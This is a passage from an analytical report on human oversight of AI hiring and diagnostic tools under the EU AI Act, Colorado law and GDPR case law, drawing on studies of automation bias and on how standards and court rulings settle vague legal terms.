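Suppose an employer sets the CV tool to recommend inviting or rejecting each applicant, and 80 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A recruiter reviews all 1,000, corrects 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrides 5% of the 920 sound ones. The review fixes 32 errors but creates 46, so the employer ends up with 94 errors instead of 80.

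Review breaks even when it fixes as many errors as it creates, which in the earlier notation means *e* × *d* = (1 − *e*) × *f*. Here *e* is the tool's error rate, and *d* and *f* are the shares of wrong and sound outputs that the reviewer overrides. The reviewer therefore needs a catch rate of

*d* = *f* × (1 − *e*)/*e*.

In the example, this is 0.05 × 920/80, or 57.5%, so the recruiter would have to catch 46 of the 80 errors to avoid making the results worse overall.

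The fraction (1 − *e*)/*e* is the number of sound outputs for every wrong one, and it grows quickly as errors become rare.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Catch rate needed if the reviewer overrides 5% of sound ones | Share of sound ones the reviewer can override if they catch 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 10% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 95% | 2.1% |
| 10 | Impossible | 0.4% |

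If fewer than about 48 in 1,000 of a tool's recommendations are wrong, a recruiter who catches every mistake but also overrides 5% of the sound recommendations introduces more errors than they remove. People also find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

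This calculation counts all errors equally. In the example, review would be worthwhile only if each correction mattered more than about 1.4 times as much as each new mistake.

### Medical scans

Researchers in Beijing ran an experiment from which both rates can be estimated. They asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans. Each clinician read the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order. The system displayed a confidence level for each diagnosis, and the researchers warned the clinicians not to rely on the system when that level was low.

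With the system's help, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The clinicians still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 assisted readings. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the clinician gave the right diagnosis without the system but a wrong one after seeing its incorrect diagnosis. The researchers attribute these mistakes to automation bias. Their share is high mainly because so few mistakes remained. Clinicians also used the system to correct 833 wrong diagnoses, more than six times the number of mistakes attributed to automation bias.

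The system misdiagnosed about 9% of the scans, and the clinicians overseeing it reached the right diagnosis in about two thirds of those cases. They rejected fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses, so they needed to catch only about 7% of its errors to offset their mistaken overrides. The clinicians and the system together were more accurate than either alone.

Non-specialists gained the most from the system and were also the most easily misled by it. On average, it helped each of them correct 36 diagnoses, compared with about 4 for each specialist, but it also led each of them into 4.5 mistakes, compared with 1.6. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had misled them at all, so an employer should not rely on overseers' own accounts of their independence.

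A study of mammograms had a much worse result. Dratsch and colleagues, whose figures appear in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the ratings themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists shown a wrong rating rated only 19.8% correctly.

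These figures do not predict ordinary performance, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. But the way the radiologists came to trust it is realistic. A recruiter who has seen months of good shortlists is in much the same position as the radiologists after the first ten scans. The knee-scan clinicians, by contrast, had a warning and a confidence rating for every case.

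### Answers that come with sources

A language model can also give reasons and cite sources, which should make its answers easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then read a model's answer and its sources, and could change their own answers. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

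The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, those who found no source that supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians whom the model had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously. Even so, citations offer little protection against a model's errors if reviewers treat their presence as proof that the answer is right.

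The physicians improved on their own answers but probably not on the model's. The published figures imply that the model was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources. The 82.6% is not based on exactly the same questions, but the comparison suggests that accepting every one of the model's answers would have produced fewer errors.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Newer trials of language models have not clearly reversed this finding. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials in which physicians with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources but did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

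Whether such results count as a success depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. Adding AI improves care if physicians would otherwise work without it, but adding a physician may make the answers less accurate if the hospital would otherwise use the model without review. The second comparison is the relevant one for the EU AI Act, under which human oversight is meant to reduce the risks that a system creates.

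### Biased hiring recommendations

A major concern with the CV tool is a bias that runs through many recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to read five CVs and choose three applicants to advance. One applicant was clearly unsuitable. The other four were about equally qualified. Two of these four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic.

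Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants showed no significant preference for White or non-White applicants. When a simulated AI system recommended only White applicants for high-status jobs, participants chose more White than non-White applicants about 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-White applicants, participants favoured them about as often. Even participants who called the recommendations poor changed their choices.

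The participants were members of the public, not professional recruiters. The applicants were equally qualified, so following the system did not mean choosing a worse one, and a recruiter who uses a recommendation to break such a tie makes no visible mistake. The discrimination appears only across many such choices, so a careful reviewer of individual files could still miss it.

Professionals in a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were less obedient, but they did not remove the bias either. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or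 a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed both kinds equally often.

Participants without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

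Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred.

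The two experiments suggest that an override button will not reliably make the CV tool fairer. Wilson's participants seldom resisted a biased recommendation. The European professionals resisted often, but the AI's bias still affected their choices, and they added their own biases. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A law that requires oversight without settling what counts as fair does not provide that guidance.

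### Seconds per claim at Cigna

Unlike participants in most experiments, reviewers at work may not have to look at each case. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx flagged claims where the treatment did not match the patient's diagnosis on a list of approved combinations, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to sign off 50.

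Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no AI and speeds up payment for routine procedures. It also said the system does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. Patients may still have to pay the bill when an insurer refuses a claim.

Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in California. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including one based on policy wording that gave decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

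The reported average does not show how many refusals were wrong, and some mismatches may be easy to confirm. But a doctor who has not opened a file cannot find a reason to depart from the list. That doctor will catch almost no errors, and the signature gives the refusal a doctor's authority without protecting the patient.

### Green's critique

Green argues that the problem lies in relying on human oversight at all, because people cannot reliably do what oversight policies ask of them. In Green's view, policies that assume otherwise make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame for harm from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it.

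Green supports the claim about people's abilities with research on police, judges and other users of algorithms. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often override risk scores, frequently to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Green argues that checking an algorithm is harder than doing the original job. An agency adopts the algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

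Blame for a system's error can shift to the people using it, as happened after police in Detroit arrested a Black man whom a facial-recognition system had misidentified. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put the system into use, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

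The evidence that people cannot oversee algorithms is more mixed than Green's account suggests. The knee-scan clinicians caught most of the system's errors and seldom introduced new ones. Green also reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed. The argument about blame rests on a few cases, which show that blame can shift but not how often. But that argument does not depend on reviewers failing because, as Green points out, even good reviewers would make it easier for managers and vendors to avoid responsibility for their own decisions.

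### Institutional oversight

Green instead proposes the institutional oversight described earlier, in which a public agency justifies an algorithm in writing and needs public approval before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm respects fundamental rights, suits the task and improves staff's decisions. Without evidence that the planned human review works, the agency should not build the algorithm into its decisions.

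An employer could apply the same idea to the CV tool by running a trial on old applications. Some recruiters would decide alone and others with the tool, and the employer would compare both groups' decisions with the tool's unreviewed recommendations. If recruiters using the tool made worse decisions than the tool alone, the employer could change the review process or drop the tool before any applicant was harmed.

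The Joint Research Centre drew a similar lesson from its experiment. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system, with continuous monitoring of outcomes and clear guidelines on when to override the AI. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, argues for compulsory testing and cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after being told how it worked.

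Institutional oversight has weaknesses too. Green designed it for public agencies, and a private employer has no electorate to approve its hiring tools. Officials could also approve a long technical report without reading it carefully. Somebody would still have to decide how good the evidence must be, and that standard is as unsettled as the meaning of "effective" oversight under Article 14. But the agency would have to set the standard before anyone was harmed, in a document that records the managers' choice rather than the operator's mistake.

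### Training, time and better interfaces

Defenders of human oversight can reply that reviewers would catch more errors under better conditions. Many people have proposed improvements, but the evidence for them is patchy. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps existing reviews of the subject, found that these reviews generally recommend remedies without bringing together tests of whether they work.

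Training is one of these remedies. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of ChatGPT's six answers. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group that received sound advice.

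Physicians who took the course could still be misled by bad advice. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Green cites older research showing that training can reduce automation bias without eliminating it.

The law could also limit overseers' workloads. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. This supports giving recruiters time to check, but more time does not guarantee more checking. Wilson's participants had about a minute for each qualified applicant and still followed biased recommendations. The non-specialists in the knee-scan study spent 8.9 seconds per scan with the AI and 16.1 without it, and were more accurate with it. Neither experiment compared time limits, so they cannot show how much a legal minimum review time would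 help.

Adding explanations to the interface has had disappointing results. In a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI and 61.7% with a deliberately biased AI. Explanations raised the second figure only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports. The explanations even highlighted that the AI was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

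Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the judgements of three other language models. The group with the warnings scored significantly higher. The trial tested all these cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. A warning based on other models would fail if they made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

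A system could instead withhold its least helpful recommendations. The knee-scan researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented about 42% of the cases in which it misled a clinician, and only 3% of those in which it corrected one. They chose the 16 scans using results from the same experiment and did not test the approach on new readers, so the real benefit may be smaller. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding predictions helped most when the human was better than the AI, and that showing all of them worked best when the AI was better. The vendor of the CV tool would therefore need to know how recruiters compare with the tool before deciding which applicants to leave unranked.

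### Independent readings

Reviewers can also make their own decision before they see the system's output. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved results. Deciding first gives reviewers an independent judgement to compare with the system's, but they may still abandon it. In Chanda's study, all the physicians recorded their own answers first, yet in 15 cases they switched from a right answer to a wrong one that a source seemed to support.

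Whether AI gives the first or second opinion may matter less than one would expect. One of the two trials described in *AI Consilium* tested both orders, and AI improved on conventional resources in each.

Independent reading also removes much of the reason for buying a hiring tool, because a recruiter who reads all 400 CVs before looking at the ranking saves very little time. Having recruiters read only a random sample this way would help an employer estimate the tool's error rate and notice patterns such as a preference for one group, but it would not protect applicants outside the sample.

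### Dignity and appeal

Human oversight can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the EU AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside non-discrimination. On this view, an employer owes a rejected applicant access to someone who can answer for the decision and listen to the applicant's explanation, even if a hiring tool makes fewer mistakes than a recruiter would.

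Error rates cannot refute this argument, because it is about how an institution should treat people. Green also accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual context require human judgement, and cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. That research records people's attitudes, but does not show that they feel better treated when a human signs the decision. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a refusal has no time to listen to the patient.

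If the purpose is a fair hearing, an inspector should check things that an accuracy test doesn't cover, including whether the applicant could give their side, whether the reviewer read it and could change the outcome, and whether the applicant received reasons. An appeal might also catch errors, because it can bring in new information. For example, the CV tool may rank someone low because of a two-year gap, and only the applicant can explain that they spent those years caring for a parent. None of the experiments described above tested reviewers who heard from the person affected.

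Appeals help only the people who file them. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that many patients would pay a bill rather than take the trouble to contest it. An employer that relies on appeals for human oversight should therefore record how many rejected applicants appeal, as well as how many succeed.

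## Settling terms directly through amended definitions, guidelines, standards and court rulings

A recruiter with the time and authority to override a CV-screening tool still needs to know which of its recommendations are unfair. Records, audits and oversight leave that judgement to the people who carry them out. Legislators, officials, standards committees and courts can instead settle what a term such as "unfair" means, though they differ in authority and speed.

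| Method | Who decides | Is the result binding? | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The legislature | Yes | "Safety component" in the EU AI Act | Eight months from the proposal for the amending law to its publication |
| Guidelines | The European Commission | No | Which systems are high-risk | Draft published 21 months after the Act entered into force, and apparently still not final in December 2026 |
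| Harmonised standard | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Companies may ignore it, but those that follow it are presumed to comply | Quality management under the AI Act | Nearly three and a half years from request to legal effect |
| Court ruling | The EU Court of Justice | Yes | "Decision" in the GDPR | Five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply |

### A new definition of "safety component"

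AI that is a safety component of a regulated product is high-risk if the product must undergo third-party assessment. The European Parliament and Council found that the 2024 definition of "safety component" did not "provide the necessary clarity" for providers to classify their systems, and that it risked making too many of them high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the definition but kept its original wording.

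| | 2024 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | A component qualifies if it "fulfils a safety function", a phrase the text does not define | The same, but the component's intended purpose must be to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property |
| Dangerous failure | A component qualifies if its failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property" | Unchanged |
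| Performance and convenience | No special rule | A system used solely for non-safety aspects of these does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety |
| Radio interference and similar risks | No special rule | If a product needs outside assessment only because of these risks, AI in it is not high-risk on that account |

The 2024 and 2026 texts give the same result for two examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which still quote the old definition. In the first, AI software adjusts the burner of a household gas boiler to save fuel, and a fault in the software could cause the boiler to produce carbon monoxide. Under the 2024 text, the software was a safety component because its failure would be dangerous. Under the 2026 text, saving fuel is clearly not a safety function and the rule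 on performance seems to exclude the software, but the exception for dangerous failures brings it back in. In the second example, the software's only task is to learn when the household wants the heating on. It is not a safety component under either text if a fault would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

The new wording matters more for software that detects when the burner needs cleaning. This software has a safety function if the manufacturer advertises it as protection against carbon monoxide, but not if the manufacturer presents it only as a way to avoid expensive repairs. An authority could still argue that a failure would endanger people. The manufacturer could reply that a boiler whose software has failed is no more dangerous than one sold without it, but that is doubtful if the household has stopped booking inspections because it relies on the software.

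The classification therefore still depends in large part on the purpose the provider states. The European Commission rates the provider's control over the classification as high where the classification depends on a safety function, and lower where it depends on the effects of a failure.

The amendment also created a new doubt. The definition covers failures that endanger property, but the exception for dangerous failures mentions only health and safety. If the worst the fuel-saving software could do was flood an empty cellar, it would seem to fall within the definition but be excluded by the rule on performance.

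Even so, courts have to apply the amendment's explanation of "safety function", whereas they could have rejected the almost identical one in the Commission's draft guidelines. Nobody has yet tested either text in a real case, because the rules for AI in products do not apply until August 2028.

### Colorado drops "substantial factor"

Legislators can also rewrite a term while cutting the duties that depend on it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have regulated systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about people, such as hiring. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so the original Act never applied. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI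 delays it.

The replacement covers tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision. The law firm Baker Botts explains that the tool's output must be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome, including by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. ZwillGen, another law firm, considers the new test somewhat narrower than the old one, which required only that the output could have altered the outcome.

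The difference could matter to the insurer that weights its recruiter's opinion at 40% and the tool and a written test at 30% each. Suppose it interviews every applicant whose weighted average is at least 65. One applicant gets 60 from the recruiter, 60 in the test and 50 from the tool, an average of 57. A score of 90 from the tool would have raised the average to 69, so the tool could have altered the outcome. But the insurer can argue that it did not, because the recruiter's opinion and the test alone would have averaged 60, still too low. The applicant can reply that the law names scoring as one way a tool affects an outcome. Both readings are plausible, so "materially influence" has its own borderline cases.

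Less now depends on the answer. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that Colorado's new law drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes that the 2024 Act required, but keeps transparency and documentation duties and gives consumers rights. The law also requires the state to issue rules, which was optional before, and those rules could clarify the new term.

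### What the Commission's guidelines settle

The Commission published its guidelines on the definition of "AI system" in February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. They list several kinds of software that fall outside it, including basic data processing and simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts a price from its historical average. This helps the small employer with a scoring spreadsheet if its analyst only averaged the records of past hires.

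Systems that use more sophisticated statistics are harder to classify. The guidelines exclude some systems that use methods such as linear regression to speed up or approximate established optimisation techniques, but accept that these systems can infer. The Act's definition depends on whether a system "infers", so a court might not accept the exclusion.

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines on high-risk classification, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, although these are not binding, so a company that departs from them should keep a written explanation.

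Under the European Commission's draft, a blanket prohibited-use clause does not keep an AI system out of the high-risk category if the company's other material promotes the banned use. For example, a company that sells a general-purpose assistant could not rely on terms of service that ban its use in recruitment if the company's website shows a personnel manager using it to rank applicants. Any limit on use has to be clear, concrete and consistent across the instructions, contracts and advertising.

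The draft also covers providers that never mention recruitment. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", especially when those uses are feasible and foreseeable. This makes it harder for providers to avoid the high-risk rules by leaving hiring unmentioned, but it may go beyond what the Act says. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and defines foreseeable misuse separately. A provider could argue in court that not mentioning hiring does not mean it intended to sell a hiring tool.

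Another part of the European Commission's draft concerns AI agents and other systems made of several components. Suppose the CV vendor replaces its tool with a recruitment agent. One component translates CVs, another puts their contents into a table, and a third uses the table to propose whom to invite. The first two components might each qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption if sold separately. The draft treats the combination as a single system, which is high-risk because the components together influence decisions about applicants. Otherwise a vendor could avoid the rules by dividing a ranking tool into components that each look harmless.

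A component can still be exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed into the decision, which would cover a program that only books interview rooms. The rule is less clear when an employer connects one company's CV summariser to another's scheduling agent, and the agent begins to invite people based on the summaries. Neither company designed the combination, so someone must decide whether the employer has become its provider. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies.

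The draft's firmest position is that a vendor cannot take a system out of the high-risk category merely by requiring a recruiter to check its output, because the duty of human oversight follows from that classification. The recruiter's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

### How a standard makes "appropriate" testable

A harmonised standard can replace a word such as "appropriate" with steps that an inspector can check. Suppose a future standard told providers of hiring tools to declare in advance what share of qualified applicants the tool would shortlist, and then to test it on applicants whose CVs had played no part in its training. The tool would pass only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above the declared share. If the tool shortlists a share *s* of *n* qualified test applicants, the lower end is roughly

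*s* − 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

If the vendor declares a share of 75% and measures 80%, the verdict depends on the number of qualified test applicants. With 400, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 76.1% and the tool passes, but with 100 it is 72.2% and the tool fails. Any two inspectors would reach the same verdict, because both would compare the lower end with the declared share.

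However, this standard would settle only how to prove a figure of 75%, not whether 75% is good enough. A vendor that declared 50% would pass more easily. To settle what "appropriate" means, the standards committee would also have to set a minimum, and one minimum might not suit both a supermarket hiring cashiers and a hospital hiring surgeons.

EN 18286, the only harmonised standard published so far under the Act, deals with procedures. *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, from CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible for EN 18286, says the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified". CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) adds that it is not specific to any sector. An auditor could use it to check whether the CV vendor has a working quality management system, but a standard written for every sector is unlikely to set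 an accuracy level for hiring tools.

### Why the standards were late and what followed

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. They approved EN 18286 in June 2026 and published it in July. Following it would create a presumption of compliance only once the Commission had published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates that publication to 14 October. The other standards were still in development in October.

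If the high-risk rules had applied on time, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks, as Cooley notes, and might have had to redo the work when a standard appeared. According to the recitals to the amending law, timely standards and guidance would also reduce the risk that authorities in different countries apply the same rule differently.

The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Companies now know when their duties begin, but as Paul, Weiss points out, the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards committees miss another deadline, providers will have to comply in December 2027 without finished standards, which the postponement was meant to prevent.

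Standards for general-purpose models are further behind, because the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It refers developers to its code of practice, which offers practical guidance but does not create a presumption of compliance.

### Should private committees decide questions of rights?

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this reliance on standards in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that private standards bodies would do the real rule-making, although these bodies had little experience with fundamental rights and the European Parliament could not veto their standards. Companies can also more easily afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings than a charity for disabled jobseekers can.

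Outsiders still find it hard to follow how EU standards for AI are developed. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Standard-setting has some safeguards. According to CEN-CENELEC, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission decides whether to give a standard legal effect, and a member state or the Parliament can formally object to a standard. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, which allows it to interpret them. In 2024 it overturned the Commission's refusal to give two organisations free access to a group of standards, mostly on toy safety.

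The objection is stronger for some parts of a standard than for others. Engineers and statisticians are well placed to decide how many test applicants a vendor needs, but they have no special authority to decide how much more often a tool may wrongly reject women than men. A standard could specify how to measure that gap and let legislators set the maximum, but companies would then have to wait for legislators to act.

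### When a score counts as a decision

Courts settle terms when somebody brings a dispute. In December 2023, the Court of Justice interpreted the word "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR in *SCHUFA Holding* (Case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a person a poor score, and a lender then refused them a loan. When asked to explain the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights it gave to different facts, saying they were a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

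If the Court had accepted this, borrowers would have had little protection. The lender, which made the decision, could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have owed the special duties that apply to automated decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was poor.

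The same reasoning could apply to hiring. If employers reject nearly everyone who gets a low score from the CV tool, the scoring might count as the decision, even if a recruiter signs each rejection. That would close much of the loophole left by the word "solely". But SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account from its own data, while the vendor of a CV tool usually processes applications on an employer's behalf. A court might therefore hold the employer responsible for both the score and the rejection.

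The ruling did not settle how much reliance on a score counts as drawing strongly on it. A lender that follows the score in almost every case draws strongly on it, but the Court did not say whether an employer that follows a tool 70% of the time does too. New York's regulator and Colorado's legislature have both struggled with much the same question. The Court also left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception for credit scoring.

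A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, February 2025), clarified what people can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but telling people how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. For the CV tool, that could mean telling an applicant that the score would have been 72 instead of 58 without a two-year gap in employment. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

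Court rulings can surprise companies because the Court's interpretation of a law normally applies from the date the law took effect, while an amendment normally applies from a future date. *SCHUFA* therefore also covered scores that agencies had produced years earlier.

The Court can rule only when a dispute reaches it. The person in the *SCHUFA* case asked for an explanation in 2018, the year the GDPR began to apply. If a ruling on "appropriate level of accuracy" takes as long after the AI Act's rules for hiring tools begin to apply, the CV vendor will get its answer in mid-2033.

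## Do the three duties resolve the uncertainty or only manage it?

Until a court or legislature settles what an "appropriate level of accuracy" is, the CV vendor still has to finish its file, an auditor may have to reach a verdict, and recruiters have to decide which rankings to change. A simple argument holds that none of this work can settle the term:

1. Every file, audit or review is about some object and judges it by some criterion.
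2. The duty to keep records, commission an audit or appoint an overseer supplies neither.
3. Where the law leaves them open, the provider, auditor or overseer fills them in.
4. That choice binds nobody else.

If these premises are true, the duties do not resolve the uncertainty. They manage it only if other people can see the choice and challenge it. Otherwise they hide it, as when a vendor documents only that its tool's accuracy is "appropriate".

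The premise about objects and criteria is hard to dispute. It applies even to a log, which only records events, because somebody had to decide which events to record. The other three premises are more doubtful.

### What the duties settle by themselves

Some duties do rule out certain readings of a term, and so resolve it for some cases. New York City's rule prescribes the impact ratio, so any competent auditor who receives the bank's hiring data will report 0.73. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that an overseer be able to override a high-risk system, so a vendor that sells a ranking nobody can change cannot call its oversight "effective".

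A duty may supply a measure or a required ability, but it seldom sets the level that is good enough. People usually disagree about the part it leaves open. New York sets no pass mark for the ratio, and Article 14 does not specify how many bad rankings a recruiter must catch. The duties also often leave open what is being measured, since the bank may publish a ratio for its own applicants or for several employers' applicants together.

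A duty can also be precise about the wrong thing. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, argues that vague privacy rules are only part of the problem, because many clear rules prescribe procedures that a company can follow on paper without protecting anyone. Suppose a law required the CV vendor to hold a meeting about bias every three months. Any two inspectors would agree on how many meetings it had held, but the count would not help them agree on what counts as bias.

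### Who fills the gaps

The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit for harms to rights, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes how the Act divides the resulting choices. Developers make some when they design a system, and standards bodies and regulators are to work out measures and acceptable levels over time. Until they do, often only the developer has made a choice.

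Teichmann suggests interpreting "acceptable" risk with a test from industrial safety, under which risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the CV vendor could cut the disadvantage for applicants with career breaks from three ranking places to one by spending €40,000. If the tool ranks 10,000 such applicants a year, the change would cost €4 per applicant in the first year. Under the test, the vendor must weigh that €4 against two places in a ranking, but the test doesn't specify how much two places are worth. The Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible", which could oblige the vendor to spend the money whatever the two places are worth. The vendor has to choose between these readings before it can finish its file.

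For the most capable general-purpose models, much of this choice takes place in a code of practice. Carey points out that over a thousand participants, including civil society groups, helped draft it, but that the companies whose models create the risk also helped define that risk. A draft of the code required developers to consider some systemic risks but moved fundamental-rights risks to a list for "potential consideration". Carey suspects that technical experts favour risks they can measure. This is plausible, although the lists don't show who wanted them arranged this way.

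The people who interpret the law's unsettled terms are not entirely free to choose what they mean. Discrimination law limits what a vendor can call fair, and a provider that departs from the Commission's guidelines should expect to explain why. Sometimes nobody interprets the terms at all. A compliance officer who copies last year's file has made no judgement, and neither has a recruiter who confirms 200 rejections with one click.

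### How private practice becomes law

One company's interpretation does not bind others, but if many companies settle on the same one, an authority may adopt it. This happened in accounting, where the profession's practices became rules that companies could not ignore. In 1938 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if they followed principles without "substantial authoritative support", which in practice usually came from the profession. In 1973 the Commission recognised the standards of a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, as having that support.

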